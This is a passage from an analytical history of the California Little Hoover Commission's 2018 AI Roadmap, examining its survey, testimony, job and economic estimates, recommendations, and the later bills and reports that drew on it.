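The unions were asking for different data as well as more data, because the kind EDD collected would not have settled the question about job quality. A projection of how many people will drive trucks does not show how many will be employees, what they will earn or whether they will have health insurance.

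### The July survey of state agencies

Sarah Gessler of the California Department of Human Resources said at the May meeting that AI was not yet part of state departments' strategic plans or business goals, mostly because the departments lacked information about it. In July, the Commission surveyed 84 state agencies about how they used AI and what it might mean for them. It received 25 replies, a response rate of about 30 percent.

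The Little Hoover Commission reported that 80 percent of respondents said their department was not using AI. If all 25 answered this question, that is 20 agencies. "Nearly 23 percent" said their department intended to use AI within the next decade.

The second percentage cannot refer to all 25 respondents, because 23 percent of 25 is 5.75. It is consistent with 5 out of 22, or 22.7 percent. Three respondents probably skipped the question, or the Commission left out their answers. The Roadmap does not explain the difference or say whether any of the agencies that planned to use AI were already using it.

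The missing replies are a much bigger problem. If the other five respondents were all using AI, the share of the 84 agencies using it could be anywhere from about 6 percent, if none of the 59 agencies that did not reply were using it, to about 76 percent, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey cannot narrow the range. In his letter at the front of the Roadmap, Nava wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of departments were not preparing for AI. Gessler's evidence supports this claim, but the survey adds little support.

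Agencies without AI might have ignored the survey because they thought it did not concern them. In that case, 80 percent would underestimate the share not using AI. But agencies with complicated or controversial systems might also have been reluctant to reply.

The answers also depended on what respondents thought AI was. The Roadmap gives three examples of its use:

- The Public Employment Relations Board automatically processed templates for notices.
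- The Office of Administrative Law calculated the due dates of assignments from legal requirements.
- The Secretary of State's office ran a chatbot that replied to messages.

The first two sound like simple automation. A program can calculate a due date by adding a fixed number of days to another date, without learning or adapting. The chatbot might have been more sophisticated, but many chatbots of the time followed a script. The Roadmap introduces these examples as uses of technology "to automate tasks" and then calls them AI. Another agency with a similar calendar program could reasonably have answered that it did not use AI.

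The survey also missed the most consequential use of AI in state government that the Roadmap identifies. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation and the Board of Parole Hearings did not reply. Both used the Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS), a tool that estimates a person's risk of committing another crime. According to the Roadmap, they used it in deciding whether to parole an inmate.

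The news organization ProPublica investigated COMPAS in Florida in 2016. It found that the tool was twice as likely to mistakenly label Black defendants as being at higher risk of committing future crimes, compared with white defendants. It was also twice as likely to mistakenly label white defendants as low risk, compared with Black defendants. ProPublica did not examine California's use of the tool, but its results are a good reason to check whether the same errors occurred in the state's parole decisions.

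The Commission already knew about COMPAS from a 2009 corrections department fact sheet, which someone working on the study had consulted in December 2017, seven months before the survey. The fact sheet could not show how the parole board was using the scores in 2018, how much weight it gave them or whether anyone had tested them for bias in California. The Roadmap does not report any answers to these questions.

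### The August meeting with technology companies

The second advisory committee meeting took place on August 23. The Institute for Advanced Technology and Public Policy (IATPP) at Cal Poly San Luis Obispo describes traveling to San Francisco for a Commission session on AI with guests from Microsoft, IBM, Adobe and a state technology office. It calls this the "Spring session," but the guests match those at the August meeting.

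Ryan Harkins, Microsoft's director of state affairs and public policy, told the commissioners that programmers can reveal what a system concluded but cannot always explain how. He suggested that the government could encourage openness by protecting the proprietary rights of companies that publicly share the assumptions in their data and algorithms. Companies could also disclose what their systems are designed to predict, known as target variables, and the outcomes they intend.

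This kind of disclosure can be useful. It might reveal, for example, that a tool said to predict crime actually predicts arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. But it would do little for someone who wanted to challenge a decision. If a bank's software turned down a loan application, the applicant would learn that the software was estimating creditworthiness, but not why the estimate was low. Harkins's proposal would also leave companies with much of the secrecy that Calo had complained about in January.

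Harkins was also the source for one of the Roadmap's examples of AI in public services. School administrators in Tacoma, Washington, used AI systems to identify at-risk students and then helped them. Within a few years, the graduation rate rose by "nearly 30 percent."

It is unclear whether the graduation rate rose by 30 percent or by 30 percentage points. If 60 percent of students had been graduating, the new rate would be 78 percent in the first case and 90 percent in the second. The Roadmap does not give the starting rate, the years or a comparison with similar schools. It also does not separate the effect of the software from the effect of the help students received. A school that gave struggling students much more attention might have improved its graduation rate even if teachers, rather than the software, had chosen the students. The Roadmap cites only Harkins for the result, and his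 employer had a commercial interest in AI.

Foaad Khosmood, a senior research fellow at IATPP, said that he wanted to see stories about people "getting hired at 55 or in their late 40s" and did not see enough of them in Silicon Valley. This is one person's observation, but it points to a weakness in plans that depend on retraining, because a 55-year-old who completes a course in data analysis still needs an employer willing to hire a 55-year-old beginner. The Roadmap includes the remark in its discussion of bias, beside a passage on the lack of diversity among people who build AI, and does not connect it to retraining.

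Khosmood and Sam Blakeslee, the institute's founding director, also asked the government to produce better machine-readable records. They drew on their experience with Digital Democracy, a free service that uses AI to make statements in state legislative hearings searchable. Machine-readable records make a government's work much easier for citizens and researchers to analyze, because they don't first have to convert documents into usable data.

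Sid Voorakkara, representing the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development (GO-Biz), said the office wanted to hear from the private sector about "how we can help pioneers be successful." GO-Biz worked with 15 regional innovation hubs, whose work included AI, and brought entrepreneurs to Sacramento to meet regulators and lawmakers.

In May, Orr had asked what the state should be willing to automate. Three months later, and probably in a different city, Voorakkara asked how the state could help the companies doing the automating. The Commission needed to hear both questions. None of the sources names a union representative at the August meeting, so it is unclear whether anyone there challenged the companies' account from the workers' side.

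### The staff's private interviews

The Commission's staff also spoke privately with at least five people. The Roadmap's endnotes list these conversations as "personal communication":

| Date in 2018 | Person | Subject in the Roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| March 15 | Laura Coleman, community colleges' Centers of Excellence | Employer surveys and local job projections |
| March 20 | Ryan Shiroi, EDD | EDD's lack of a separate unit to study why occupations had changed |
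| July 9 | Jennifer King, Stanford University Center for Internet and Society | Unintended consequences of AI |
| July 13 | Ray Mueller, One Concern | AI for emergency response |
| September 11 | Scott Gregory, California Department of Technology | Chatbots and open data |

Coleman and Shiroi spoke to the staff before the May meeting, so the staff already knew about some of the state's data problems when they planned it. Coleman then appeared at the meeting, where others could question her. The Roadmap cites only a private conversation with the staff for Shiroi's information.

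King, the Stanford center's director of consumer privacy, said there was "a lot to be gained" simply from having people walk through the potential unintended consequences of AI. An agency could do this before buying a system, at little cost and without waiting for a new law. Before the Medi-Cal launch, for example, someone could have asked what employees would do if the system crashed.

Mueller worked for One Concern, a company whose software predicts the effects of natural disasters. The Roadmap cites him and a 2016 trade press article for its account of the company's work with emergency centers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Woodside. The software gave the centers instant recommendations on which places to help first and where to send resources. The Roadmap does not report how accurate the recommendations were or whether any center had relied on them in a real disaster.

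Gregory, a deputy director of the Department of Technology, was the last state official to give evidence, less than three months before publication. His department was beginning to consider how AI could help people communicate with the government, such as by adding chatbots to state websites. It was also thinking about expanding its open data platform.

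## How the evidence became the November 2018 report

In addition to gathering evidence at its public sessions, the Little Hoover Commission reviewed what it called "hundreds of articles and white papers." Most of the Roadmap's 195 endnotes cite news stories, company and government websites, and reports from think tanks and consulting firms.

Some of the Roadmap's most striking numbers came from firms that advise clients on AI. PricewaterhouseCoopers claimed that software can review mammograms 30 times faster with 99 percent accuracy, and Accenture estimated that AI could save US health care $150 billion a year by 2026. The Commission did not explain how either firm reached its number. Its list of top reports dates Frey and Osborne's 47 percent estimate to September 2017, although the endnotes correctly give 2013. Readers of the list could therefore mistake a five-year-old estimate for a recent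 one.

Much of the reading took place late in the study. More than 30 endnotes cite web sources accessed between September 5 and 10, after the last public session. Many of these sources support the Roadmap's education chapter, which found that the community colleges offered no associate degree in AI and that the state's new computer science standards for schools did not cover ethics. One check was a search of the community colleges' website for "artificial intelligence," which produced no results. That is weak evidence about what 114 colleges taught, because a class can cover machine learning under another name. Nobody from the colleges had a chance to comment on these findings at a public session.

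### Adoption, publication and the main finding

The Commission held a public meeting to consider adopting the draft. Industry Insider's *Little Hoover Considers AI Report* announced it for 2:30 "today" at 925 L Street in Sacramento, with teleconference sites elsewhere in California and in Chicago, but printed no date. The endnotes do not establish the date either. They show that someone consulted a source on November 26, the day before publication, but the commissioners may already have approved the draft by then.

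Nava addressed his November 27 letter to the leaders of both parties in the Legislature. He asked for action in 2019, when a new Governor would be in office, and warned that wildfires, homelessness and health care costs would compete for lawmakers' attention.

The Little Hoover Commission's main finding was that the state government as a whole was "not AI savvy" and was not well prepared for the changes that smarter machines would bring. The state had no strategic planning or clear leader for AI. The Commission named three partial exceptions: GO-Biz, the Department of Technology and the Department of Food and Agriculture.

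It made ten recommendations:

1. The Governor should appoint an AI special advisor in the cabinet, who would write a plan for state government and report every year.
2. Each state agency or standalone department should have a chief AI officer.
3. Independent offices, such as the Controller, the Treasurer and the governing boards of the public universities, should be encouraged to name one too.
4. Every agency should plan how to use AI ethically and limit its harm to jobs.
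5. State government, school districts, universities and training providers should create a plan to prepare workers for new skills.
6. The state should collect better data on jobs and skills, and share it widely while protecting privacy.
7. The state should create an AI commission with members from industry, government, nonprofits, unions and academia.
8. The state should encourage investment and research in AI within an ethical framework.
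9. The state should collect better data on jobs at risk, possibly through an added EDD survey.
10. The state should promote apprenticeships and other training for workers whose jobs AI may displace or change.

### Where the recommendations came from

An endnote that names a witness is good evidence that the Commission used what that person said. If the report contains an idea similar to a witness's but doesn't cite them, the evidence is weaker, because several people may have suggested the idea or the staff may have thought of it themselves. The text of the ten recommendations has no endnotes, so most of their origins have to be inferred.

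Recommendation 9, on jobs at risk, has the best-documented source. A box beside it lists two problems with the employment surveys, both raised at the May meeting, and the endnote cites Gonzales, Wessen and Mann. The Commission therefore proposed that the state consider requiring EDD to add a survey with questions on automation and AI. It also wanted the results broken down by region, industry, education, age and other characteristics.

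This survey would ask the missing question about automation, but the Commission did not propose making answers compulsory, so companies that ignore other voluntary surveys could ignore this one too. The Commission also did not recommend an economic model like Washington State's or a larger role for the community colleges' research centers.

The unions probably influenced the report, but their influence is undocumented. Recommendation 5 stresses the need to consult current workers and their unions, especially in state government, and asks for apprenticeships as an early step. This closely matches Orr's request in May that front-line workers help plan new systems. The call for training in Recommendation 10 could have come from many sources, since Atkinson and Bernhardt had also supported training and the state budget already funded new apprenticeships.

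The Commission did not turn the unions' concern about job quality into a recommendation. The Roadmap does mention job standards for truck drivers, an idea from Steve Viscelli's September 2018 report on driverless trucks for UC Berkeley's labor center and a nonprofit. Viscelli estimated that autonomous trucks could replace up to 294,000 long-distance drivers while creating many local driving jobs, which tended to pay badly. The Commission presented living wages and good conditions for these drivers as the researchers' suggestion.

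Calo's influence is harder to judge. The endnotes cite two of his publications but never his testimony. The commission he had proposed would mainly give expert advice, while the one in Recommendation 7 would develop demonstration projects, bring the successful ones into state services and promote the use of data science. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 976* (2019), Chau, who wrote a bill to create the Recommendation 7 commission, later explained this design by saying that choosing projects took more analysis and subject expertise than the Little Hoover Commission's study had allowed. The new commission would have done that work.

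Recommendation 2 conflicts with Calo's advice against hiring separate experts for every agency. One officer per agency would be cheaper than a whole team, but the state would still have to compete with technology companies to recruit many specialists. The Commission did not estimate what the new posts would cost, which is surprising because part of its purpose is to promote economy in government.

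Two proposals from the January hearing got no further than the discussion. The Roadmap cites Atkinson's testimony for the idea of telling unemployment insurance applicants about the training option, then lists changes to the insurance program among its open questions. One of the policy options, "public sector procurement rules," resembles Calo's idea of using state purchasing to influence AI, but the Commission did not credit him. Another option, industry standards for disclosing data sources and programming assumptions, resembles what Harkins of Microsoft had proposed in August.

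The Commission's ten recommendations do not include testing COMPAS, the risk assessment tool used in parole decisions. The special advisor would oversee the "safe, beneficial and transparent" use of AI in state government, which could include such a test. But the Commission could have recommended one specifically, since it had already identified COMPAS as a tool with evidence of racial bias elsewhere.

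### The estimate of 1 million to 11 million jobs

The Little Hoover Commission called its best-known estimate, of 1 million to 11 million California jobs affected, "within the realm of possibility" and said the exact effect was hard to predict. The table applies four national percentages from the Roadmap to the state's 18,783,600 employed people.

| Percentage and source | What it measures | Result for California |
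|---|---|---|
| 5 percent, McKinsey, January 2017 | Upper limit on the share of jobs that machines could take over completely | 0.94 million |
| 23 percent, McKinsey, December 2017 | Share of US workers whom automation could displace by 2030 | 4.3 million |
| 47 percent, Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Share of US employment at risk of automation | 8.8 million |
| 60 percent, McKinsey | Share of *occupations* in which machines could do roughly a third of the work | 11.3 million, if wrongly treated as a share of jobs |

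The misreading behind the upper figure appears in the Roadmap's introduction, which refers to "job changes or alterations of up to 60 percent." A later chapter describes McKinsey's finding correctly, but the Commission still published the wrong calculation.

McKinsey's 60 percent figure is a share of occupations, so it doesn't show how many jobs are affected. In an economy with ten occupations, for example, six might meet McKinsey's threshold. Those six could account for 20 percent of jobs or 90 percent, depending on how many people work in them, and the figure would be 60 percent in either case.

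The lower end of the range counts jobs that machines could take over completely, while the upper end is meant to count jobs that would change. Both groups are "affected," but a claims clerk who is laid off needs very different help from the state than one who spends a third of the day on new tasks. Because McKinsey put full automation at less than 5 percent of jobs, the figure of 1 million is closer to a maximum than a minimum for complete job losses.

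McKinsey's 23 percent estimate would have been a better starting point, since it refers to workers and has a date.

The Commission dropped the claim's caveats when it announced the report. In the notice carried by YubaNet (2018), Nava gave the job estimate's range in the same sentence as an economic forecast that ran from "now" to 2030. Readers could easily assume that the job estimate also runs to 2030, but the Roadmap gives no date for it.

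### How $13 trillion became $400 billion

The Roadmap also based its economic forecast for California on McKinsey's September 2018 estimate that AI would add $13 trillion to the world economy by 2030. It says this "roughly translates" to well over $400 billion for the state. The Roadmap does not show the calculation, but the endnote cites California's gross domestic product and the International Monetary Fund's figures for the world, so the staff evidently scaled the estimate by California's share of world output. That share was about 3.4 percent in 2017, and 3.4 percent of $13 trillion is about $440 billion.

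This method assumes that every economy gains from AI in proportion to its current size. California could gain much more than its share because so many AI companies are based there, or less if most of the benefit goes to places that catch up by adopting the technology. Proportional gains are an odd assumption because the Roadmap reproduces a PricewaterhouseCoopers chart about which regions would gain the most. It is also unclear whether the $400 billion is the extra output in 2030 alone or the total for the whole period.

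### Learning before regulating

Nava wrote that the urgency of acting "cannot be overstated," but the Commission wanted to move quickly only on leadership, planning and training, and preferred to wait on regulation. The Roadmap lists five regulatory options, from voluntary disclosure standards to official approval of some AI products before sale, without choosing among them. Industry Insider's *Watchdog Report* listed all five as recommendations, which made the Commission seem much more eager to regulate than it was.

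The Little Hoover Commission argued that a single state can be "both a leader and a potential roadblock." California had led the country on car fuel efficiency, but strict rules on AI might leave both the state and the nation worse off in a competitive field. They could also discourage people from using AI where it would give better results at lower cost. The Commission concluded that, in the short term, the state should learn about AI's promise and pitfalls "long before taking permanent and disruptive action." On privacy, it likewise wanted lawmakers to see how well the new California Consumer Privacy Act worked and whether it suited AI.

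This is a reasonable argument against regulating the whole market early. A bad rule can be hard to repeal, and the Commission had collected little evidence about which rules worked. The argument is much weaker for systems that the state buys and uses. If California required a bias test before using a tool in parole decisions, companies could still sell AI to everyone else, and the state could drop the test if it proved useless. Waiting also left inmates exposed to any errors in COMPAS, which the state was already using.

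Learning first works only if someone collects the information. Johnson (2026) reported in *California admits using high-risk AI* that state officials had found six high-risk systems in use, a year after reporting none, and that some of the six should have been in the earlier report. More than seven years after the Roadmap, the state had still been failing to identify its own high-risk systems, even though it had to report them every year. This strengthens the case for having started an inventory in 2019, which would not have been permanent or disruptive.

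### The 2019 bills and the Commission's later work on AI

Legislators took up the Roadmap within months, but none of the four main bills that drew on it became law. The Assembly Committee on Accountability and Administrative Review's *Mid-Session 2019 Legislative Summary* (2019) records that appropriations committees, which review what bills would cost, held back three. The Governor vetoed the fourth.

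| Bill and main author | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 976, Chau | An eight-member commission to plan AI demonstration projects | Passed the Assembly; held in Senate Appropriations |
| AB 459, Kiley | Minimum standards for the state's use of AI | Held in Assembly Appropriations |
| SB 348, Chang | A strategic plan for AI in state government, with advisers and AI officers encouraged | Passed the Senate; held in Assembly Appropriations |
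| AB 594, Salas | At first a chief AI officer and a commission; later, guidelines for the state's use of AI | Passed both houses; vetoed |

AB 976 followed Recommendation 7 closely, and the Little Hoover Commission supported the bill. It stopped on August 30, 2019, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2019). AB 459 depended on AB 976, which would have created the commission that was to draft AB 459's standards. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, those standards would have covered appeals against AI decisions and records of how the government used AI. Such records might have helped officials find the systems missing from the state's later report.

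AB 594 got furthest. Its author, Rudy Salas, argued that "most" state agencies, 80 percent, did not use AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 594* (2019). He was generalizing about the whole government from the answers of at most 25 survey respondents. The final version, in Vote Smart's *AB 594* (2019), required the Department of Technology to adopt guidelines by January 1, 2021, covering matters such as ethical use and benefits to workers. LegiScan's *Votes* shows that the bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 79–0.

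Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 594 on October 2. Newsom (2019), in *AB 594 Veto Message*, wrote that the law was unnecessary because the Department of Technology was already responsible for evaluating AI and a new Future of Work Commission was studying AI's effects on jobs. He directly disagreed with the Roadmap, which had found that the state had no single clear leader on AI even though the department already existed.

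In fall 2020, the department launched an AI discussion group open to anyone interested. Ethan Rarick, the Little Hoover Commission's executive director, said in Techwire's *Oversight group offers artificial intelligence recommendations* that most of the 2018 recommendations "remain important issues." The Commission was still asking for a cabinet adviser, agency plans, an AI commission and better data on jobs.

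The commission returned to the subject in 2024, after generative AI, which creates text and images, had come into wide use. The commissioners met on November 7 to consider a draft, according to YubaNet, and published *Artificial Intelligence and California State Government* in December. Some of the report's nine recommendations revive ideas from 2018, including a state AI council and a way for workers to give their views. Others, such as a state computing center for AI, go further. The recommendations also include better procurement and risk assessment, according to Industry Insider; purchasing rules had been only an option in 2018.

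The new report still proposed no scheme for regulating AI, according to Government Technology's *California Employees Should All Get AI Training*. Brian Justie of the UCLA Labor Center called its proposal for mandatory training "divorced from reality" and saw little evidence that AI would make government more efficient. Beier, who had led the 2018 subcommittee, argued that training would prevent a divide between people who understood the technology and those who had no chance to learn. A separate report, described by YubaNet, recommended using AI to help people get food aid, since nearly a quarter of eligible Californians were not enrolled in CalFresh, the state's main food assistance program.

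Larson (2026) reported in *Little Hoover Commission to hold hearing on data center and electricity policy* that the commissioners were due to consider a draft on data centers and electricity in February 2026. The California Emerging Technology Fund (CETF, 2026) dates the finished report to March. The Commission also scheduled a hearing for August 27, apparently in 2026, to review what the state had done about the 2024 recommendations.
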